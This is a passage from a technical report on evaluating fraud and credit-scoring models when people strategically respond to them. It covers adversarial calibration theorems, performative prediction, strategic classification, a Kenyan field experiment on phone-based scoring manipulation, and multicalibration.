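Lenders wait longer, since a one-year loan can default in its twelfth month. The OCC's 2011 guidance recommended "early warning" measures for slow outcomes, beginning soon after a model comes into use. A lender might count missed first payments. Under the guidance, these measures complemented back-testing, which the bank still had to do once enough time had passed.

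### Calibration against any opponent

A theorem would support this view if outcomes arrived at once. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who may randomize can stay calibrated in the long run against any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent who reacts to the forecasts. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper, which circulated as a report in 1991, on the grounds that the result "cannot be true".

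The theorem describes a game. In each round the forecaster announces a probability while the opponent chooses whether the outcome is good or bad, and then both see what happened. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole history. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual version, in which only the forecaster's random choices are hidden from the opponent.

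Without randomness, the forecaster loses because the opponent can work out each forecast in advance. The opponent chooses a bad outcome if the forecast risk is below 50% and a good one otherwise, so the average gap between forecast and outcome is at least 50 percentage points.

Randomness helps because the opponent no longer knows which forecast the next outcome will count against. Suppose that cases scored 4% have so far included three more frauds than the scores predicted, and cases scored 5% have included one fewer. The forecaster chooses 4% with probability 1/4 and 5% with probability 3/4. If the next case is a fraud, it will either worsen the excess at 4% or reduce the shortfall at 5%. The excess is three times as large, but the forecaster is a third as likely to add to it, so on average the two effects almost cancel. The same is true if the case is honest. (The quantity that stays nearly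 level is the sum of the squared gaps.)

The forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighboring scores, unless some score has no gap, in which case the forecaster uses that one. A forecast of 0% can never be too high and a forecast of 100% can never be too low, so somewhere between them there must be a score that has been too low next to one that has been too high. The procedure in *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), which Hart considers the simplest of the explicit constructions, hedges between neighboring forecasts in this way.

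Hart's own proof is shorter, but it doesn't construct a method. Suppose the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including the probabilities behind any random choices. The forecaster could then announce the true probability of each bad outcome, rounded to one of N evenly spaced values. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N), and chance adds at most ½√(N/T) on average after T cases, so the total is at most 1/N when T is at least N³. The forecaster can therefore meet this bound against any known strategy. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that a single randomized strategy meets it against every opponent, even when the forecaster doesn't know the opponent's strategy. With a million cases, N can be 100, which guarantees an average error of at most 1 percentage point.

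### How fast the error can shrink

Hart's bound allows the total calibration error, summed over all T cases, to grow like T^(2/3). The ECE is that total divided by T. Nobody improved the exponent of 2/3 for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues lowered it by an unspecified amount in 2025, and Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, lowered it to 0.66294. Their proof also relies on the minimax theorem, so it does not provide an efficient way to compute the forecasts. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gives an efficient method, again with an unspecified improvement in the exponent. Dagan and colleagues also showed that an opponent can force the total to grow at least as fast as T^0.54389.

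Tiny changes in the forecasts can greatly change the ECE. If half of all cases are bad and every forecast is exactly 50%, the error is zero, but if the forecasts differ from 50% by tiny, distinct amounts, each case becomes its own group and the error is large. Smooth calibration error avoids this by treating nearby forecasts almost alike. Ji and Gu (2026) proved in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that its best possible total is of order √T.

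| Measure | Total error after T cases | Average error after a million cases, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, best known guarantee (Dai and Fishelson) | T^0.66294 | 0.95% |
| ECE, best known lower limit (Dagan and colleagues) | T^0.54389 | 0.18% |
| Smooth calibration error, upper and lower limit (Ji and Gu) | √T | 0.1% |

An opponent who tosses a fair coin cannot force a smooth error of √T, because the forecaster can cancel past errors by adjusting later forecasts slightly. Ji and Gu's opponent makes bad outcomes more likely whenever there have been more of them than forecast, and less likely whenever there have been fewer. The forecaster must then overshoot a probability already above 50% to cancel an excess, or undershoot one already below 50% to cancel a shortfall. This makes the forecasts too extreme, which is itself a calibration error. If the excess or shortfall reaches √T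 ÷ 3 anyway, the opponent makes every later outcome the same, so the gap can never close.

The smooth measure also removes the need for randomness. Ji and Gu cite a 2025 deterministic method whose forecasts over T cases differ from a perfectly calibrated sequence by at most 2√T + 1 in total. For a million cases, that is an average of at most about 0.2 percentage points per case.

Calibration can also leave an opponent with almost nothing to gain from clever timing. Suppose a player keeps its forecasts of the opponent's moves calibrated and always makes the best decision given the forecast. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, explain that in the long run the opponent then earns no more than it could by committing to one strategy to which the player responds as well as possible.

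Spending limits weaken this result. A player with a fixed budget can't know whether to spend now or save for later, and no method can guarantee that it will do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. A fraud team with a set number of investigations a month faces the same difficulty. Fikioris and colleagues recover part of the protection with new forms of calibration, but only if the player learns after each round what every available action would have earned.

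### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem concerns the average record, which is little guide to the next case. Foster and Hart (2023) point out that if it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is as well calibrated as one who is right every day. The forecaster in Hart's proof likewise uses only past forecasts and outcomes, and needs no details of the current case. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) calls calibration a weak guarantee on its own for this reason. Calibration within groups is a stronger condition, and it has a version for people who respond to the score.

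Averages can also hide long periods when a score is wrong. If thieves avoid the shop's low band for the first 450,000 payments and then commit fraud on 0.2% of the next 450,000, a score of 0.1% is calibrated over the whole period, even though in the second half the shop accepted twice as much fraud as it expected.

The forecaster must also see every outcome before making the next forecast. A shop never learns what would have happened with many of the payments it blocks, and it learns about the others late. At 100,000 payments a month, a 120-day dispute period leaves about 400,000 payments unresolved at any time. The simplest way to adapt the theorem to a delay is to run many forecasters in rotation, each waiting for its last outcome before it forecasts again. Here that would take about 400,000 forecasters. Over ten months, or a million payments, each would handle only two or three, far too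 few for any useful guarantee.

Even with instant outcomes, the guarantees allow errors that are large compared with the risks that matter to the shop. After a million cases, an error of 1/√T is 0.1 percentage points, as large as the fraud rate in the low band, so the true rate there could be zero or double the score. Hart's guarantee of 1 percentage point is looser. In the parcel example, thieves could move 524 of the 900 high-scored frauds into the low band before the ECE reached 1 point, and the miss rate would rise from 9% to 62%.

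More data would reduce the error only slowly. The shop would need 100 million payments, or about 83 years of business, to bring an error of 1/√T down to 0.01%, which is a tenth of the low band's fraud rate. Under Hart's bound, it would need a trillion payments.

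## View two: report performance after people have responded

Recalibration corrects a score only after people have found its weak points. Some computer scientists and economists would instead predict how people will respond, and report the error rate the model will have after they do. Suppose that for four in five of the thieves who learned to use the cardholder's address, intercepting a parcel costs less than they gain from an accepted order. A shop that knew this could predict that 720 of its 900 high-scored frauds would move to the low band. Before losing any parcels, it could report a fraud rate of 0.89% for payments scored 0.1%, and a miss rate of 82%. It could also calculate these figures for other models and launch a better one.

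### A game with two moves

Hardt and colleagues treat classification as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move before the other responds. The owner of a model publishes it, and then each person may change his or her features at a cost. People make the least costly change that gets them accepted if acceptance is worth more to them than the change costs. Otherwise they stay as they are. The owner wants the decision to match what each person deserved on the original features.

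Suppose a lender scores 10,000 applicants from 0 to 100, with higher scores for those who look safer, and the scores are spread evenly over the range. Applicants whose honest score is above 60 will repay, and the rest will default. If nobody responds, a lender that sets the threshold at 60 makes 4,000 loans, and none of them default.

A loan is worth 1 to an applicant, and each extra point takes effort worth 0.1, perhaps time spent moving debts between accounts. Applicants will therefore add up to 10 points, and everyone with an honest total between 50 and 60 will reach 60. The lender now approves 5,000 people, and 1,000 of them (20%) default.

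Raising the threshold to 70 solves the lender's problem. Only people with honest totals above 60 find it worthwhile to raise their totals to 70, so the lender again approves 4,000 people and none of them default. The threshold has to rise by the full 10 points that applicants can add.

Good borrowers are worse off as a result. The 1,000 applicants with honest totals between 60 and 70 used to get their loans without any effort. They now spend an average of 0.5 each on extra points, half of what the loan is worth to them, and someone with an honest total of 61 spends 0.9. Applicants as a group spend the same on extra points as they did before the threshold moved, but the people spending are now those who will repay instead of those who will default.

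If costs differ between applicants, some good borrowers can lose their loans. Suppose each point costs half of the applicants 0.2, so they can raise their totals by only 5 points. At a threshold of 70, the lender turns away 250 of them who have honest totals between 60 and 65 and would have repaid. At a threshold of 65, those 250 get loans, but so do 250 applicants from the other half, who can raise their totals further, and who have honest totals between 55 and 60 and default. Every threshold from 65 to 70 produces 250 mistakes, and the lender's choice only changes how many are good borrowers refused and how many are loans that default.

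With many features, the owner needs to find more than a single shift. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding even an approximately best rule is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they give an efficient method for a common kind of cost, in which each set of features has a price and people pay the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs the price of 50 books. With enough examples, the method comes as close as the owner likes to the best accuracy any rule could achieve against people who respond this way.

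### Stable and optimal models

People can make a prediction wrong without trying to game it. If a navigation system sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, that road stops being the fastest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) surveys research on such effects, which began with a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and others. The central concept in this research is the distribution map D, which assigns to each model θ the stream of cases and outcomes, D(θ), that follows when someone deploys θ. An evaluator who takes the second view reports the error of θ on D(θ).

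Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on stream D. Researchers in this field look for two kinds of model:

- A stable model θ_S has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) of any θ. No other model would do better on the stream that θ_S itself produces.
- An optimal model θ_O has the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)) of any θ, with each model judged on its own stream.

The lender can get stuck at a stable model that is far from optimal. Suppose it learns how every applicant would have turned out, and adjusts its threshold whenever a nearby one would have made fewer mistakes on the latest applicants. At the starting threshold of 60, everyone who climbed to reach it defaults, so the lender raises the threshold a little, and applicants climb to the new one. At 62, a fifth of the climbers are people who will repay. At 65, half of them are, and the lender stops, because turning the climbers away would now reject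 as many good loans as bad ones. Of its 4,500 borrowers, 500 default, or 11%. A threshold of 70 would have no defaults, but the lender sees no reason in its latest data to raise the threshold that far.

An analyst can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on data collected after its deployment and seeing whether it improves. Checking whether it is optimal also requires knowing how people would respond to every other model.

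Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. Suppose a lender sets everyone's interest rate from one forecast default rate, θ, and higher interest causes more defaults, making the true default rate 2% + Lθ. With L = 0.5, a forecast of 2% leads to a default rate of 3%. The lender forecasts 3% next time and gets 3.5%, then 3.75%, and so on toward 4%, where the forecast equals the default rate. The stable forecast is 2% ÷ (1 − L), which is 20% at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, each increase in the forecast raises defaults by at least as much, and the forecasts climb until they reach 100%.

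Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, use L as a general measure of sensitivity. They compare the streams that two models f and g produce by the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference in probability that the streams give to any event. The map has sensitivity L if

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × (distance between f and g).

Retraining on enough data converges if Lβ/γ < 1, where β and γ are the greatest and smallest curvatures of the average loss. For squared error in the forecasting example, β equals γ, so the condition is L < 1.

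*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates retraining in a case chosen because manipulation matters a great deal in it. An ordinary regression has a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 after people respond. Retraining on the new behavior lowers the error to 1,491, but the next retraining raises it to 4,215. After 1,000 rounds, the error is still jumping between about 1,100 and 8,400. Yet the error on the latest training data is below 2 in every reported round, so a team that tested each version only on its own training data would have thought every version was accurate. A regression that allows for people's response in advance has an error of 7.3 on the training data and 6.9 after they respond.

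### Calibrated forecasts that change the outcome

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954 Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that a forecast can still be right on average after people react to it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, and these forecasts satisfy a much stronger condition than being right on average.

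The property is multicalibration, which means calibration within every group of a stated collection. In Perdomo's setting, a case with features x arrives, the model announces a risk p, and the outcome y then depends on both x and p. The dependence can take any form, including a sudden jump when p crosses a threshold. For every test c in a chosen collection, the forecasts must satisfy

|E[c(x, p) × (y − p)]| ≤ ε.

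If c is 1 for gift-card orders and 0 for everything else, the left side is the gap between actual and predicted fraud rates for gift cards, times gift cards' share of all payments.

To find the forecasts, Perdomo runs an online calibration algorithm of the kind that works against any opponent. After n cases, the algorithm has produced n versions of the model. For each new case, the final model picks one of these versions at random and uses its forecast. With probability 1 − δ, its error on every test is at most the algorithm's own average error plus

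4 × √((ln(number of tests) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ n).

With 100 tests, a million cases and 95% confidence, this term is 1.1 percentage points, and a standard algorithm can add up to 1 more point. Because the error is weighted by group size, the guarantee allows an error of up to 21 points in a group with a tenth of the cases. This bound is very loose for a shop whose low-scored payments have a fraud rate of 0.1%.

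Perdomo also proves that multicalibrated forecasts can be useless. In the example, which has no features, the outcome occurs with probability p + 1% if the forecast p is 50% or lower, and with probability p − 1% if it is higher, so no single forecast can be right. But a forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, and no test that treats nearby forecasts alike can detect an error. These forecasts explain none of the variance in outcomes. Their squared error is about 1/4, the same as forecasting 50% for a coin toss and the worst possible in this example. A forecast of 0% would make the outcome occur only 1% of the time, with a squared error of 0.01.

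Perdomo shows that multicalibrated forecasts are always stable, but the example shows that they can be as far from optimal as any forecast. A report of calibration after people have responded should therefore also state how accurate the forecasts are and compare them with forecasts that would have led to different outcomes.

All of this assumes that the distribution of cases stays fixed. In the notation of the covariance identity, every weight w is 1 and only the true risk η can change. The referral site changes w and the parcel thieves change the model's inputs, so Perdomo's theorem covers neither. The method also needs this assumption. Each outcome depends on the forecast for that case, so the error of the random mixture is the average error of its versions. If senders chose their cases after studying the whole mixture, they might send a stream of cases that none of the versions had received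 before.

### Prediction sets for a stable model

Mahrous and Di Pietro let the stream of cases change as well as the outcomes, and they seek a different guarantee. They study conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes for each case instead of a probability. For a loan, the set can be "repays", "defaults" or both, though a set with both doesn't help the lender. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true outcome.

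To get 90% coverage, a lender could take 999 past loans that it didn't use to train its model. It calculates how surprising each outcome was, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that outcome, and takes the 900th smallest value as a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.85. The prediction set for a new loan then includes every outcome with a surprise of 0.85 or less. A loan with a 10% predicted risk of default gets only "repays", because a default would have a surprise of 0.90. A loan with a 30% risk gets both outcomes. Coverage will be at least 90% on average even if the model is poor, as long as the new loan comes from the same stream as the 999.

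Because people can respond to the model, Mahrous and Di Pietro ask for coverage on the stream of cases that a stable model produces. They prove that once L reaches 1, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee this coverage in all environments unless it sometimes returns every possible outcome for every case.

The proof uses two environments that are almost identical. In the first, the true default rate is e above the forecast, capped at 1 − e. In the second, it is e below the forecast, with a floor of e. Both have L = 1. The only stable forecast is close to 100% in the first environment, at which nearly everyone defaults, and close to 0% in the second, at which nearly everyone repays. An informative set with good coverage therefore has to be "defaults" in the first and "repays" in the second. But if e is 0.01%, the expected number of defaults among 1,000 borrowers differs by at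 most 0.2 between the environments, so the lender can't tell which one it is in. For any sample size, there is an e small enough to hide the difference.

The result rules out a guarantee that covers every environment with that sensitivity. A lender that knew which way its own borrowers were drifting could still produce useful sets, even when L is 1.

Below 1 the guarantee is possible, but it needs more data. In the forecasting example, the stable default rate is the base rate divided by 1 − L. If the lender's estimate of the base rate is off by 0.1 percentage points, its stable forecast will be off by 0.2 points at L = 0.5 and by a full point at L = 0.9. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so making up for this takes 1/(1 − L)² times as much data:

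| Sensitivity L | Data needed, compared with no response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 time |
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 11 times |
| 0.9 | 100 times |

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no informative method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. They also give a method that matches the rate when the loss is smooth and evenly curved. The method retrains until the model settles, averages the later versions, deploys the average and sets the cutoff from a fresh sample of the cases that arrive afterward. Their method for less regular problems may need data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, which is 8 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9.

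The fresh sample is important even if the model hasn't quite settled. If the model is a distance d from the stable one, coverage falls short by at most L × d. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the method on real credit records with simulated manipulation. When they set the cutoff from the old records, coverage fell well below the 90% target as manipulation grew stronger. The retrained version stayed close to 90%, but its prediction ranges were wider.

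A small L lowers the data requirement, but L can be hard to interpret. In one of the paper's examples, a bank lends to everyone whose score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above a threshold. L is then the effect of a loan on the chance of repayment multiplied by the density of applicants at the threshold. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points and applicants are twice as dense there as they would be if spread evenly, L is 0.4. The same bank would get an L of 0.004 if it measured its threshold on a scale from 0 to 100. A value of L therefore means little unless the analyst also states how to measure the distance between two models.

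Coverage is an average over all cases, which is a serious weakness when bad cases are rare. If 2% of borrowers default after people have responded to the score, a lender could predict "repays" every time and report 98% coverage while approving every borrower who was going to default, a miss rate of 100%.

Perdomo's theorem places no limit on L, but Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that this is consistent with their result. Multicalibration requires probabilities to be right on average within groups, while an informative prediction set must exclude at least one outcome. In a group where half the borrowers default, a forecast of 50% is calibrated, but a set with 90% coverage must usually include both outcomes.

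### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested whether predicting the response works with real people. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of how they used their phones. The app resembled those of Kenyan digital lenders, which use phone records to decide how much to lend. Financial rules barred the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them.

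In some weeks, participants had no reason to change their behavior. In others, the app offered a random reward for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Björkegren and colleagues used these weeks to estimate how costly each behavior is to change. They assumed that the cost rises with the square of the change, in which case

change in behavior = reward per unit ÷ cost parameter.

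The estimated parameter is 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, in cents. For a reward of one cent per text or call, a typical person would therefore send 29 more texts in a week but make only two more calls. The most manipulative tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behavior as the least manipulative tenth.

They then built two kinds of scoring rule for characteristics such as income and intelligence. They fitted the standard rules to people's normal behavior and the robust rules to the behavior they expected once people tried to earn the reward. For income, the standard rule took 0.40 cents off a person's payment for each text sent, because people with high incomes sent fewer. The robust rule took off only 0.11 cents per text, plus another 0.12 if it was sent in the evening, and relied mainly on outgoing calls.

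In the last weeks of the study, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use looked like that of a particular type of person, such as a high earner. Some participants knew only the target, while others also saw the formula and a calculator showing how much each behavior would earn. The table gives the typical error in dollars (the root mean squared difference between what people received and what they should have received), averaged over all the characteristics.

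| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behavior, no reward | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Prediction for a published rule | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Actual error, secret rule | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Actual error, published rule | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the formulas were published, the robust rules had 11% lower error than the standard ones. When the formulas were secret, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Björkegren and colleagues report that publishing a formula raised error by 23% for the standard rules and 9.3% for the robust ones, but they measure both increases from the error of the secret standard rules. Compared with the robust rules' own error when secret, the increase was 11%.

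The table also shows that, for the standard rules, the error measured on normal behavior was 21% below the actual error after publication. For the robust rules, the researchers' prediction was only 3% too low, which is the best evidence so far that an evaluator can forecast performance after people respond. But the same method predicted an error of $7.78 for the standard rules, 68% above the actual error. It seems to have overestimated how much people would change their behavior when a rule rewarded something easy to change.

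The gains may well be smaller elsewhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight explain in the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they picked characteristics partly because the two kinds of rule differed on them, which favors characteristics that are sensitive to manipulation. Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in income. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage could have been due to chance.

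The participants were also ordinary people with one phone each and a few dollars at stake. Björkegren and colleagues cite a press report about a man who studied a digital lender's decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Estimates from volunteers in Nairobi could be badly wrong about someone like him.

### Responses that make people safer

A borrower who pays off a debt to qualify for a loan may have become a better risk. Hardt and colleagues judge decisions by people's original features, so in their model, approving this borrower counts as a mistake. That is the wrong standard for many lenders. Suppose that nine in ten of the applicants who raise their scores from the 50s to 60 do so by improving their finances, and will now repay. With the threshold at 60, only 100 of the lender's 5,000 borrowers default. If the lender raised the threshold to 70 to stop gaming,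 it would turn away 900 people who would have improved and repaid.

The distribution map avoids this problem, because D(θ) includes any change in the outcomes. An evaluator who measures the error on D(θ) doesn't need to decide which applicants were gaming the model and which improved. The difference between gaming and improvement matters more when choosing what to reward. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023), an earlier version of their paper, describes proposals to use only features that affect the outcome, so that trying to score well can improve the outcome, as an exam can lead students to learn the subject. But a model restricted to such features may predict less accurately. Perdomo also mentions the option of choosing a loss that rewards good outcomes as well as, or instead of, accurate forecasts.

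Some scores are meant to change the outcome they predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students may not graduate, so that staff can help them. Suppose a student has a 40% risk of dropping out without help and a 15% risk with it. The school needs both figures to decide whether to help. A score of 15% is calibrated after the response, but if the school took it to mean that the student needed no help, the risk would go back up to 40%.

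### People who misjudge the model

Predictions of how people will respond to a model usually assume that they know the model and respond in the way that benefits them most. In Kenya, participants who did not know the formula mostly guessed wrong. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction that the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% among those who saw it. When the standard rules were kept secret, their error was only 3% higher than on normal behavior. An evaluator who assumed that everyone knew the formula would have greatly overestimated the damage.

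A secret model may perform better while people are confused about it, but Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, since information can leak and outsiders can learn about a model from its decisions. People in the Kenyan experiment had little chance to learn this way because each challenge lasted less than a week, whereas a thief who tries a thousand stolen cards gets a thousand decisions to learn from. The basic theory of performative prediction also leaves out this kind of learning because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, it assumes people respond to each model with no memory of earlier ones. An operator with a secret model could report two error rates, one for people's current level of knowledge and one for people who know the formula, as Björkegren and colleagues do.

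### Estimating the cost of a response

To predict how people will respond, the operator has to know what responding costs them. In the points example, the lender chose a threshold of 70 because it believed that each point cost 0.1. If a point really costs 0.2, applicants can raise their scores by only 5 points, and the lender turns away 500 people who would have repaid. If a point costs 0.05, they can raise their scores by 20 points, and 1,000 of the 5,000 people the lender approves will default. The default rate would then be 20%, but the lender would have reported zero.

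Hardt and colleagues used data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, to test how much such errors matter. They based the cost of changing a message on the revenue the spammer would lose. For example, removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were far from the true ones and there was only a little gaming. Combining their classifier with standard ones often gave a good balance between accuracy on honest cases and resistance to gaming.

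The Kenyan researchers measured costs by paying people to change their behavior, and they offer versions of the method for people whom the operator sees only once and for models already in use. They also tried a cheaper approach, asking online workers and experts how people would respond. The answers barely differed between behaviors. For the behaviors in the income and intelligence rules, the surveys implied cost parameters between 3.8 and 5.9, while the experiment gave values from 0.035 to 3.5. Even so, by the researchers' own model, an income rule based on the surveys would achieve about four-fifths of the improvement that one based on the experiment would, although the surveys gave no improvement for intelligence.

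None of these methods works well for professional fraudsters, who won't volunteer for experiments and have reason to lie in surveys. Their costs can also drop suddenly, for instance when someone starts selling a tool that disguises a computer's location. The operator can try to raise those costs, for example through random audits. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from small pilot launches and, if it is 1 or more, limiting how strongly the model's predictions affect decisions. When the response is unknown, they point to prediction sets that hold for the worst plausible response, although those sets may be much wider than necessary.

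## View three: report the worst case over a stated set of shifts

Professional fraudsters are hard to predict, so some statisticians and computer scientists don't try to forecast what they will do. They state a limit on how far the stream of cases could shift and report the highest error rate possible within that limit. If the actual shift stays within the limit, the error rate won't exceed the reported figure, whatever the senders want and however much money or effort their choices take.

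An evaluator can state the limit by listing groups of cases that senders might favor and making the score correct within each group. Or the evaluator can leave the groups unspecified and assume only that nobody can single out less than a certain share of the cases in a score band.

### Repairing one group at a time

Multicalibration, the condition that Perdomo's forecasts satisfy, began as a fairness requirement. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) worried about lenders that assign everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability matches the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community, but it is unfair to the members who are good borrowers.

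Their definition starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap. A score is multicalibrated with tolerance ε if, for every group S in the collection and every score v,

|E[η | case is in S, score = v] − v| ≤ ε,

with an exception for at most a share ε of each group. The collection should contain only groups that someone could pick out from the recorded data, for example with a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

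The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can start with a score of 50% for everyone or with an existing model. It then works as follows:

1. Take one group and one score level, and gather the cases in that group with roughly that score. Skip them if there are very few.
2. Compare their average score with the share that turned out bad.
3. If the gap is larger than the tolerance, add it to the score of each of these cases.
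4. Continue until no group has a gap that large at any score level.

Suppose the shop runs this algorithm on its original 100,000 payments with two groups, all payments and gift-card orders, and that the groups' fraud rates differ only within the low band. Among gift-card orders scored 0.1%, 4.5% are fraudulent, so the algorithm raises their scores by 4.4 percentage points. The 89,000 payments still scored 0.1% have a fraud rate of about 0.05%, so the algorithm lowers their scores to match. The shop now also checks the gift-card orders, which costs $1,000 and saves $9,000. Its monthly cost falls from $28,000 to $20,000.

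The algorithm eventually stops because each repair moves the scores closer to the true risks. Closing a gap of g in a set of n cases reduces the sum of squared differences between score and true risk by n × g². The gift-card repair reduces it by 1,000 × 0.044², or about 1.9, and the second repair by 0.02. The sum cannot go below zero, and the algorithm ignores small sets and small gaps, so the number of repairs is limited. For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any large change it makes to a model's scores is an improvement.

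Finding the gaps is harder. Each repair changes which cases share a score, so the algorithm keeps testing new sets on the same data and could start correcting chance patterns. To prevent this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues let the algorithm see an estimate from the data only when its current guess is far off, and they add noise to the answers. With γ as the share of cases in the smallest group, the number of cases they need is of the order of

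log(number of groups) ÷ (ε^5.5 × γ^1.5).

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points and groups of at least 10% of cases, the theorem's bound is 10 million cases before the logarithm and constants. With a tolerance of 0.1 points and groups of at least 1%, it is about 3 × 10¹⁹. That much data is enough for any collection of groups and any pattern of risk, though a single month of data is enough to reveal the gift-card gap. But a shop whose low band has a fraud rate of 0.1% could not rely on the theorem to certify its scores.

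The running time also grows with the number of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that no general method avoids this growth for rich collections of groups unless some standard cryptographic assumptions are false.

Feng and colleagues note that multicalibration typically takes at least tens of thousands of cases, but a team with less data can still test whether any badly calibrated group exists. In their test, they train several models on part of the data to predict where the score is wrong. They sort the remaining cases by predicted error, largest first, and keep a running total of the actual errors. If the models have found a badly calibrated group, the total climbs steeply and then levels off. They compare its peak with the peaks in simulated data where the score is within tolerance. A high peak is good evidence that a badly calibrated group exists. A low peak doesn't rule one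 out, because the models may have missed a group that a sender could still find.

### Why calibration survives the sender's choices

By the covariance identity, a sender who multiplies the frequency of each kind of case by w(x) changes the rate at score v by

E[w × (η − v) | score = v] ÷ E[w | score = v].

Multicalibration keeps the numerator small for every weighting in the collection. The groups so far count each case as either in or out. *Universal adaptability* (2022), by Kim, Kern and colleagues, lets each case count by any amount c(x). As in Perdomo's tests, the average of c(x) × (y − score) must be within ε of zero for every c in the collection. Suppose that, for each score v, the collection contains the function that equals w(x) for cases with that score and zero for all others. If w averages 1 over the natural distribution, the new rate at v differs from v by at most ε divided by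 the share of the new stream that scores v. If ε is zero, the score stays calibrated when the sender reweights cases by w.

The shop does not need to know in advance which orders the sender will make more or less common. Once gift-card orders have their own score of 4.5%, they can become ten times as common or disappear, and every score will still be right. The scores will also stay right if the sender multiplies gift-card orders by ten and doubles night-time orders, provided the collection covers both groups and their overlap. Any small errors remaining in the groups will grow with the weights.

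A researcher with data from one hospital may want to estimate how common an outcome is among patients elsewhere. The usual method is to reweight the data, which requires estimating new weights for each new population. Kim and colleagues instead build one multicalibrated predictor and average its predictions over the patients in each new place. They call a predictor universally adaptable if, for any new population, this average is about as accurate as the estimate from the best reweighting in a chosen class. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that the estimate will be good if the class contains the true weighting, even though the researcher had no data from that population when building the predictor.

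That result concerns the overall average, so the collection only needs to contain w. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) adds a theorem under which multicalibration also carries over to the new population. It also reports that in recent studies multicalibrated predictors did as well as standard reweighting, and often better, both overall and within subgroups. Those studies are useful evidence about populations that differ for ordinary reasons, but a sender looking for cases whose risk is misestimated will be drawn to whatever the collection leaves out.

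### The riskiest share of a score band

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the original population, rather than a list of groups, and look for the one where the model does worst.

For a score band, α is the selection limit, and the most harmful choice is to send only the riskiest cases, so

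worst band error rate = average true risk of the riskiest share α of the band.

In finance, this average over the worst part of a distribution is known as conditional value-at-risk.

Calculating an upper limit on the error rate in the sender's selection does not require knowing the individual risks. If the band has n cases and an error rate of v, it contains v × n bad cases. The selection contains at least α × n cases, and at worst it includes all the bad ones. Its error rate therefore cannot exceed v/α.

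In the shop's low band, gift cards are 1,000 of 90,000 payments, or 1.1%. If a sender can single out that share, the limit on the fraud rate is 0.1% ÷ 1.1%, or 9%. The actual worst rate is 4.5%, because half the frauds are spread among ordinary goods, where this sender cannot find them. Both figures in the table assume a sender who can see what is in the basket but knows nothing else about the risk.

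| Selection limit α | Payments singled out | Worst fraud rate | v/α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 45,000 | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| 11% | 9,900 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 1.1% | 1,000 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4.5% | 100% |

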